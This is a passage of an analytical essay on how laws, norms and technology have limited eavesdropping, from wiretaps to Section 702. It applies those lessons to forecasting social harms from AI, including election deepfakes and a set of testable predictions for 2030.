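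The sharpest fall after a rule change was in the FBI's searches for Americans in the Section 702 database. The bureau used almost 3 million search terms relating to Americans in 2021, about 1.9 million of them in a single investigation of foreign hackers. In 2022 it used about 4 percent as many, after changing its software so that agents had to choose to include the database, which they had previously searched by default. Congress made that setting law in April 2024, as one of 56 changes. CyberScoop (2026) reported that supporters and critics still disagreed on what to conclude from the numbers about the reform.

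Judging by the dates, the statute probably reduced the count less than the FBI's own rules did. The count had already halved again in 2023, before Congress acted, though it fell by another 90 percent in the year of the new law. The FBI tightened its rules after the surveillance court had repeatedly criticised its searches, and while it needed Congress to renew the power. The threat of a stricter law probably contributed to the earlier fall.

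Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, but that programme had achieved little. Agencies value Section 702 more, and the government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The law has since lapsed but the collection has continued, so nobody yet knows whether Congress can take away a power that agencies rely on.

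Researchers have little direct evidence on whether wiretap laws deter eavesdroppers, because nobody counts illegal taps. The lack of evidence came up in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a Supreme Court case about a radio host who had broadcast an illegally intercepted call. The government argued that punishing people who publish such recordings would discourage others from making them, but the majority found no empirical evidence for this.

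Economists have measured the effects of privacy law better online. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites through the start of the European Union's data protection law in May 2018. Within a week, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology companies when serving European visitors. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely. The study covers web tracking rather than eavesdropping, but its finding fits the history of wiretapping, in which bans that nobody enforced had little effect.

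### Where listening stalled without a rule

Court-ordered wiretapping in the United States has declined twice without any tightening of Title III, the federal wiretap law. Orders fell by more than a third between 1973 and 1979, and by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025. Some causes of the recent decline had nothing to do with privacy. Homeland Security investigators reported 23 wiretaps in 2025, down from 133 the year before. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, their agency attributed the drop to government shutdowns, new enforcement priorities and the loss of staff.

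Changes in the telephone network have also hindered surveillance. For most of the twentieth century, police could tap lines easily because AT&T, which ran most of the network, helped them. Fitsanakis (2022), in *The Listeners*, a review of Brian Hochman's history, attributes this help partly to a sense of national duty and partly to the company's wish to protect its monopoly from regulators. After the monopoly broke up in the 1980s, thousands of smaller companies had no such reason to help, and digital exchanges made the old techniques obsolete. Federal wiretap orders still rose sevenfold between 1980 and 1996, so Fitsanakis goes too far in concluding that agencies could no longer tap telephones. But the difficulty was serious enough that Congress passed a law in 1994 to restore police access by making companies build it in.

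Simmons (2007), in *Why 2007 Is Not Like 1984*, argued that over 150 years new technologies have mostly increased privacy, and that many of the government's surveillance tools are a response to this. Encrypted messaging is the best example since then. No law made WhatsApp encrypt its users' messages, and by 2025 encryption was defeating about a third of the wiretaps that American prosecutors reported. Most users chose a messenger because it was convenient, and the company decided to encrypt their messages. A company can also reverse that decision, as Meta did on Instagram.

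Opened archives have generally shown that agencies collected more communications than officials admitted but listened to fewer than critics feared. Snowden's documents confirmed that ECHELON existed, but not that the NSA intercepted every European email. The NSA's collection of telegrams stayed hidden for thirty years, however, and few critics before 2014 had imagined that the agency could record all of a country's calls.

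### How long the limits took

How long it took to limit a new way of listening depends on what counts as a limit. Illinois banned telephone tapping in 1895, soon after police began using it, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Berger v. New York* (1967, reproduced on FindLaw). New York banned it the same year. About two decades later, a legislative committee found that New York's police were tapping lines anyway, with the telephone company's help. The table therefore counts only limits that changed what the listeners did.

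| Capability | First use | First limit that changed practice | Years from first use | Years from public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone taps by American police | 1890s | Title III, 1968 | About 75 | 52, from the New York hearings of 1916 |
| Bulk collection of Americans' phone records by the NSA | 2001 | USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | 14 | 2, from Snowden's disclosures |
| Smart-speaker recordings | 2014 | Federal settlement over children's recordings at Amazon, 2023 | 9 | 4, from the reports of 2019 |
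| Client-side scanning in Xinjiang | 2017 | None | 9 so far | No limit yet |
| Client-side scanning of encrypted messages in the EU | Not used | Exclusion from the temporary scanning rules, 2026 | The limit came first | 5, from Apple's announcement |

Several of these dates are debatable. The Drug Enforcement Administration had collected records of Americans' calls to many foreign countries since 1992, which would add nine years to the delay for phone records. The attorney general stopped that programme in 2013, after Snowden's disclosures and before any new law. Many of the smart-speaker companies paused their staff's reviews of recordings within months of the first news reports, so embarrassment changed their practices about four years sooner than the regulator did. The European exclusion expires in April 2028, and governments may drop it sooner.

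Congress acted on phone records two years after the public saw proof, so secrecy explains most of that delay. It does not explain the delay over wiretaps, which New Yorkers had known about since 1916. Five cases are too few to show that limits now arrive faster, and the Chinese case contradicts that idea.

### The case against crediting the law

American judges rarely refuse a wiretap. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2005* records one refusal and 1,773 authorised taps that year. In 2015 judges refused none of 4,148 applications (The Washington Times, 2016). A sceptic could reasonably argue that Title III permits wiretapping more than it limits it.

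A low refusal rate is weak evidence of how strictly judges review surveillance applications, because it could mean that they approve everything or that prosecutors bring only applications that meet the standard. The surveillance court does sometimes refuse. In January 2025 it rejected an FBI request to use a classified technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or devices the bureau wanted to monitor.

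Title III also limits wiretapping by making it expensive. It requires agents to avoid recording conversations unrelated to the case, so somebody usually has to listen to calls live and stop recording when the talk turns to, for example, the suspect's children. Part of the high cost of a tap therefore comes from the law, so law and labour are not fully separate explanations. Software that could do this filtering would lower the cost without any change in the law.

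Rules have also shifted surveillance to other methods. The wiretap ban pushed eavesdroppers towards hidden microphones in the 1950s, and agencies still buy location data that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Both cases weaken the claim that the law protects privacy in general, but they also show that the rules had some force, because eavesdroppers would not otherwise have needed to work around them. The alternatives usually gave them something other than the content of telephone calls. Purchased location data, for example, can show that someone visited a clinic but not what they told the doctor.

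Brian Hochman gives another reason to doubt that law and norms slowed surveillance much. In an interview with Publishers Weekly, he described American concern about wiretapping as moments of alarm followed by long lulls, during which governments and other institutions encroach on people's rights. A case from New York in 1916 fits this pattern. History News Network's *How the Public Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love Wiretapping* recounts that legislators recommended restraining the police and prosecuting the detective William Burns, who was accused of helping them tap a law firm. Burns paid a $100 fine, and in 1921 he took charge of the federal bureau that later became the FBI, where he approved frequent wiretaps, including one on a senator.

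The largest expansions fit the theory less well. Congress gave police the power to tap phones in 1968, when wiretapping was in the news, and the Bush administration expanded the NSA's collection within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. The public was not complacent in either year, but it feared riots, crime or terrorism more than eavesdropping.

### How strong were the norms?

Pollsters have measured norms about eavesdropping for decades, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In 1974 the General Social Survey, a long-running University of Chicago study, asked Americans whether, everything considered, they approved of wiretapping. About one in six did. In the poll Hochman cites from the same year, nearly 70 percent approved of police wiretapping with a warrant. The mention of a warrant probably accounts for most of the difference. If so, the public objected mainly to unsupervised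 wiretapping, and Title III met that objection for most people, which makes it hard to separate the effect of norms from the effect of law.

What people do is often a better guide than what they tell pollsters. Josephine Lau, Benjamin Zimmerman and Florian Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 smart-speaker owners, who also kept diaries, and 17 people without one. Many of those without a speaker saw no use for it or distrusted the manufacturers. The owners expressed few worries, accepted a loss of privacy in return for convenience, and rarely used controls such as the mute button. The sample is small, but ownership figures are consistent with these findings. In Edison Research's annual survey, about 23 percent of Americans owned a smart speaker in early 2019, just before reporters revealed that staff listened to some recordings, and about 35 percent did by 2022. Ownership then levelled off, probably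 because most people who wanted a speaker had one, as no new rule explains the change.

Norms are weaker still when the privacy belongs to someone else. In an experiment at MIT, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker asked students for their friends' email addresses. Offering a free pizza made students much more willing to give real ones, including students who said they cared about privacy. An email address is far less sensitive than a conversation, but someone who records a dinner with an AI device makes the same kind of choice, since the user gets the summary and the other guests bear most of the risk.

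Norms have had more effect where objectors could act on them easily. A company lawyer can remove a note-taker from a meeting with one click, and a bar could ban Google Glass without losing much business because few customers owned a pair. These objections limited recording in particular places, but there is little evidence that they had a lasting effect on what companies sold.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

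Some forecasts may have failed because people believed them. In a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a prediction that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. He had given an example in a 1936 paper: Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer encouraged them to form unions, and the unions helped to prevent this. The 1948 paper also illustrates the opposite case, with a sound bank that collapses after a false rumour of insolvency makes its depositors withdraw their money.

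Self-defeating forecasts cause a problem for anyone keeping score. Merton warned that a false prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right". A forecaster whose warning did not come true can do the same by claiming that the warning worked. To support such a claim, the record should show four things:

1. The people who made the rule knew about the warning and acted on it.
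2. The rule covers the danger that the warning described.
3. No other cause would have produced much the same rule at about the same time.
4. The predicted outcome was on its way, and the rule stopped it.

Hal Lipset displayed a bugged olive at Senator Long's hearings in 1965. Congress had certainly heard the warnings about bugging, since members entered parts of Dash's book into the record of every major hearing on the privacy of communications between 1959 and 1968. The 1968 law also banned the sale of bugging equipment, including devices like the olive, and that ban would be hard to explain without the publicity.

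The police powers in the same law had other causes. In *The Wiretapping Problem Today*, published in the year of the hearings, Schwartz (1965) noted growing pressure to authorise taps, partly because courts and legislatures had tried to restrict them, and partly because of crime and new technology. Two years later the Supreme Court struck down New York's eavesdropping law in *Berger*, and after *Katz* police needed a statute that provided for warrants, which Senator McClellan wrote. Something like the warrant system would probably have passed even if Lipset had not appeared at the hearings.

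It is unclear whether the ban on private bugging prevented the future that Life magazine described. Bugging a home took hours of skilled work, and freelancers like Bernard Spindel charged so much that most homes would not have been bugged even without a law against it. The 1965 hearings probably helped end an open trade in listening devices, but the wider forecast would have failed anyway.

The campaign against Apple's scanning plan in 2021 is stronger evidence that norms slowed surveillance. Apple had built the system and intended to release it that year. More than 90 organisations signed a letter asking the company to drop it, and Apple paused within a month, citing the feedback. No law forbade the plan, cost was not an obstacle, and child-protection groups were pressing Apple to go ahead. Flaws that programmers had found in the image-matching software are the main rival explanation, but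 Apple maintained that it could deal with them, and it later gave reasons similar to the campaigners'. Apple advertises privacy as a reason to buy its phones, which made it unusually sensitive to this kind of criticism.

The campaign prevented Apple's scanning, but nobody can know what governments would have demanded of a system that never launched. The same warnings had less effect on governments. The European Commission proposed compulsory scanning eight months after Apple's pause, and Britain passed a scanning power in 2023. Apple, which had customers to lose, paused its plan in four weeks, but opponents needed more than four years to get compulsory scanning out of the European text.

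## What does the record teach about forecasting social harms from AI?

Anyone forecasting a social harm from AI today faces much the same problem Harry Kalven faced in 1967. The technology plainly works, but nobody knows who will use it on whom. The history of eavesdropping offers some guidance, but it covers only one kind of harm and a few dozen cases, so every lesson from it has exceptions.

### Lessons from the eavesdropping cases

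Forecasters do better when they make separate claims about capability, deployment, reach and effect. Life magazine and Justice Douglas were right in 1966 that a determined listener could bug almost anyone, but wrong about how far the practice would spread. AI forecasters have made similar mistakes. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast of AI through 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". His predictions about its social effects mostly got the direction of change wrong, as he conceded.

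When forecasters split a forecast into steps, people may multiply the probabilities as if the steps were independent. But if a state that buys a listening system nearly always uses it on everyone, deployment and reach are almost a single step.

Harm also tends to come first to people who cannot refuse it. The forecast that technology would expose most of a population's messages or calls came true for Uyghurs, WeChat users, Palestinians and American prisoners, none of whom could rely on a court to stop it. Anyone who watched only middle-class Americans would have missed all four cases. This pattern holds better for harms that institutions impose than for harms from products people choose. AI note-takers first became popular among San Francisco founders, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the harm some users suffered from AI companions and flattering chatbots surprised most observers.

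The gap between invention and wide use has usually been long. Diffie and Hellman published their method for agreeing on an encryption key in 1976, and a billion WhatsApp users had end-to-end encryption forty years later. Amazon's speaker arrived a decade later than Gary Marx had predicted for such devices. But those delays arose partly because people had to buy new hardware, and software can reach existing phones in a day. Delays are shortest where one authority can order the change. Three in five Russians were using the messenger Max nine months after the government required it on every new phone.

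Forecasters tend to predict better tools for eavesdropping and overlook better tools for preventing it. Few people in the 1960s expected telephones to encrypt conversations by default, yet encryption defeated about a third of the wiretaps that American prosecutors reported in 2025. This protection lasts only as long as companies and governments allow it, as Instagram's users and Apple's British customers have found.

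The most useful habit is to identify the scarce resource that limits a harm and watch for when it becomes plentiful. Rented cloud storage let Israel's Unit 8200 go from recording suspects to recording millions of people, and language models are now similarly reducing the labour needed to analyse recordings. But warnings that a limit is about to disappear have often come too early, as Richard Rovere's warning about automatic recorders did in the 1950s. Forecasters should therefore choose a measure of scarcity in advance, such as the price of transcribing and summarising an hour of speech.

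### Do failed alarms discredit new ones?

Some writers draw the simpler lesson that people always panic about new technology, so the latest panic should be taken less seriously. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made this case in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He blamed panics on nostalgia, on a press that profits from bad news, and on people's habit of thinking that media harm others more than themselves. He argued that people usually adapt, so anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to prove the danger first. *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), by Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, similarly described privacy fears that rise when a device is new and fade once people become familiar with it.

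The psychologist Amy Orben also studies these panics but reaches a different conclusion. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a cycle with four stages:

1. The public becomes worried about a new technology.
2. Politicians gain from the worry and hand the search for answers to scientists.
3. Scientists start almost from nothing, because they treat each technology as unlike the last.
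4. Their results come too late to guide policy, and a newer technology restarts the cycle.

Orben opens with radio. Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben complains that research is too slow to steer the technology while it still matters. She does not infer from Preston's conclusion, odd as it sounds now, that worries about new technology are baseless.

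Fears about radio are also a poor guide to fears about eavesdropping. Preston made a claim about radio's effect on its listeners, which is hard to measure. Eavesdropping is something other people do to a speaker, and a leaked file or court record can sometimes show whether it happened.

Thierer's critics can reply that some alarms fail because people heed them, as Apple did in 2021. They can also argue that a run of failures is evidence only about the conditions in which it happened. Suppose ten warnings of the same harm have failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate from a short run, adds one success and one failure to the tally and puts the chance that the next warning comes true at 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. Now suppose there is an even chance that whatever held the harm back has gone, and that without it the harm is as likely as not. The estimate becomes:

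0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 50% = 29%

The ten failures help us estimate the 8 percent but not the other two numbers, which are guesses. Someone who wants to raise an alarm will be tempted to guess high.

Cases where people could not act on a warning could help decide between the two views. The harm should appear in those cases if alarms fail because people act on them, but not if they fail because they were exaggerated. The eavesdropping record supports each view in part. Residents of Xinjiang had no way to resist phone searches, and police searched phones in bulk. American households bought smart speakers despite warnings, and the continuous recording that critics feared did not happen. Wiretap law may have restrained the makers, so even this case does not fully support Thierer's view that the alarms were exaggerated.

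Falling concern doesn't show that a fear was exaggerated. Castro and McQuinn expect exaggerated fears to fade, but fear also fades when people get used to a loss, which is what Brian Hochman thinks happened with wiretaps. A better test is whether listening grows soon after it starts to take less labour, and grows fastest where the rules are weakest. Unit 8200's archive fits that pattern. American prisons offer another test, because the recordings already exist and the phone company Securus was trying out AI search in 2025. If such companies are analysing every call within a few years, the labour needed to listen was the main thing protecting prisoners' privacy.

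### Slow institutions and fast adopters

A warning about social harm from AI is more urgent if AI spreads quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They distinguish AI methods, the applications built on them, and adoption, each of which moves at its own speed. In the examples from Narayanan's slides of the same title, a language model is a method, a code editor that uses it is a product, and people who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. The last stage is adaptation, when organisations and laws change. Better models do little to speed up adaptation, so the argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down.

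*AI 2027*, which appeared two weeks earlier, describes a much faster course. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI to automate AI research in 2027 and to surpass human abilities across the board soon afterwards, at which point old adoption rates would be a poor guide. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the inference from past technologies more directly. It argues that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not show AI will go on behaving like electricity.

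Both camps can find support in the 2025 adoption figures. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. At a similar stage, the personal computer had reached about 20 percent and the internet about 30 percent. But generative AI assisted only 5.7 percent of working hours, up from 4.1 percent nine months earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor stress figures of this second kind. Almost a year after ChatGPT offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024.

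Some of their evidence is now out of date. ChatGPT took a year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, which they read as a sign that early curiosity had run out. By October 2025, OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts what share of American working time generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answer was 18 percent. A straight-line extension of the rise that Bick and colleagues measured gives about 17 percent, so the typical expert expected steady growth.

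Surveillance is a special case because it does not need millions of adopters. Hospitals, schools and small firms must each change how they work before AI transforms an economy, but a single agency that already holds recordings of a whole population can run a model over them. The NSA's surveillance in the Bahamas, for example, did not require Bahamians to adopt anything. Courts, budgets and procurement rules can still slow such an agency, though how much they do so varies greatly between countries. A review on the legal site Jotwell argues that the case for patience does not cover laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings of real people.

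### Deepfakes in two elections

Deepfakes test these lessons well because the warnings were recent, specific and nearly unanimous. The 2024 presidential race was "supposed to be the 'first AI election'", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Experts warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

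The capability existed. Two days before the New Hampshire primary that month, thousands of voters received a call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. A magician had made the recording for $150. Biden won the primary anyway, as a write-in candidate.

Researchers found little evidence that AI fakes had decided elections in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes that the magazine Wired had collected worldwide. They saw no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that the makers of the rest could have produced something similar cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI had changed the result of the British, French, European or American elections it studied. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections,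 though Meta has an interest in a low number and fact-checkers miss fakes they do not recognise. None of this work could rule out a small effect in a very close race.

On the scale used for eavesdropping, the 2024 forecast was right only about capability. Doctored pictures were already cheap, and the forecasters underestimated how hard it is to get voters' attention and change their minds. Alexander Coppock and colleagues had tested 49 political advertisements, mostly from the 2016 campaign, in 59 experiments, and found that the average one moved voting intentions by less than one percentage point. AI made advertisements cheaper to produce, but production cost was never the main obstacle to winning votes with them.

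Campaigns also avoided generative AI because they feared a backlash from voters and the press, according to a November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact. That restraint weakened in 2026, and an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology attributed part of the change to the Trump administration's regular use of AI images.

Spending on AI-generated political ads then rose more than 3,000-fold in two years, which a forecaster who assumed slow diffusion would have missed. The Wesleyan Media Project estimated it at $50,000 for the whole of the 2024 elections, according to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put it at about $20 million on 33 ads in May 2026 and just under $80 million on at least 164 ads by 4 September. The final figure for the midterms was $187 million,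 according to Nieman Lab (November 2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*.

The project misses some AI advertisements, because it finds them through disclaimers, news reports and its coders' judgment, and no federal law requires a label. Of the advertisements it had found by September, 69 percent had no label. It also counts any use of AI, much of it openly absurd. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos 2026) describes advertisements that show a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles as Batman and a candidate for governor of California as a gladiator. The $187 million is under 2 percent of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for all advertising in the cycle.

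It is still unknown whether the money won votes. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported in late October that the electoral effect was yet to be seen. Pro-Republican sponsors paid for 80 percent of the AI advertisements that the Wesleyan project had found by September, yet the Democrats won the midterms, as Reuters reported in November 2026. That is only weak evidence that the advertisements were ineffective, since the president's party usually loses ground in midterms. Other evidence also suggests that the sponsors gained little. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers were more likely to prefer advertisements made by people. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, made the AI attacks on him a campaign theme and labelled one of his own advertisements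 "Made by humans, not AI."

Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, describes experts who now also worry that voters will doubt real footage, not just fall for fakes. Donald Trump showed how this might work in August 2024, when he falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-made. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support when the evidence was text, but not when it was video. The video result may not last if people come to trust video less.

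The lesson about rights was a better guide to deepfakes than the election forecasts were, because the serious harm fell mostly on people those forecasts left out. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace reported that 96 percent of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic, and nearly all of those used women's faces without their consent. Few victims had a law to rely on. In May 2025, more than seven years after the first deepfakes appeared, Congress made it a federal crime to publish such images.

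### "AI will end private conversation", rewritten for 2030

That sentence doesn't specify a date, a listener or a way to test it. The table turns it into five claims about the end of 2030, covering capability, deployment, encryption, reach and effect. The probabilities are rough judgments, and readers can substitute their own.

| Claim for the end of 2030 | Test and data source | Starting rate | Chance |
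|---|---|---|---|
| Software can transcribe and summarise every American mobile call for under $170 million a year | Companies' list prices, multiplied by CTIA's count of call minutes | About $1.7 billion at the cheapest 2025 prices | 75% |
| A government runs language models over most of the calls or messages of at least a million people | An official admission, a court finding, or leaked documents that two news organisations have checked | No documented case | 40% |
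| Encryption defeats fewer than 15 percent of the wiretaps American police install | The federal courts' wiretap report for 2030 | 35 percent in 2025 | 10% |
| A quarter of American adults use AI to record or transcribe other people's talk in person every month | A national survey that asks the people doing the recording | No survey; probably under 10 percent | 30% |
| Thirty percent of American adults say surveillance has led them to talk in person instead of by phone or online | A repeat of a question Pew asked in the winter of 2014–15 | 14 percent of those who had heard of the government's programmes | 20% |

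The price claim is the most likely to come true because it requires prices to fall only about 37 percent a year, and AI prices have generally fallen faster. The encryption claim is the least likely because the share of taps that police cannot read has been rising. It could still come true if police stopped tapping suspects who use encrypted apps, so anyone scoring it should also check the number of taps.

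Checking the deployment claim depends on leaks, so a "no" in 2031 would mean only that nobody had found such a system, and somebody should score the claim again ten years later. The recording claim relies on reports from people who record others, because the people they record often don't know. It needs a proper starting rate, which a survey in 2027 could supply. The last claim's baseline dates from soon after Snowden's disclosures, when worry about surveillance was unusually high, so 30 percent is a demanding target.

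Users can propose questions like these on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus. The nearest existing question from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is about people talking to AI, not to each other. The median expert expected 15 percent of American adults to use AI for companionship or emotional support every day by 2030, up from 6 percent. Someone who confides in a chatbot rather than a friend usually leaves a record with the company that runs it, so conversation could become less private even if all five claims in the table failed.
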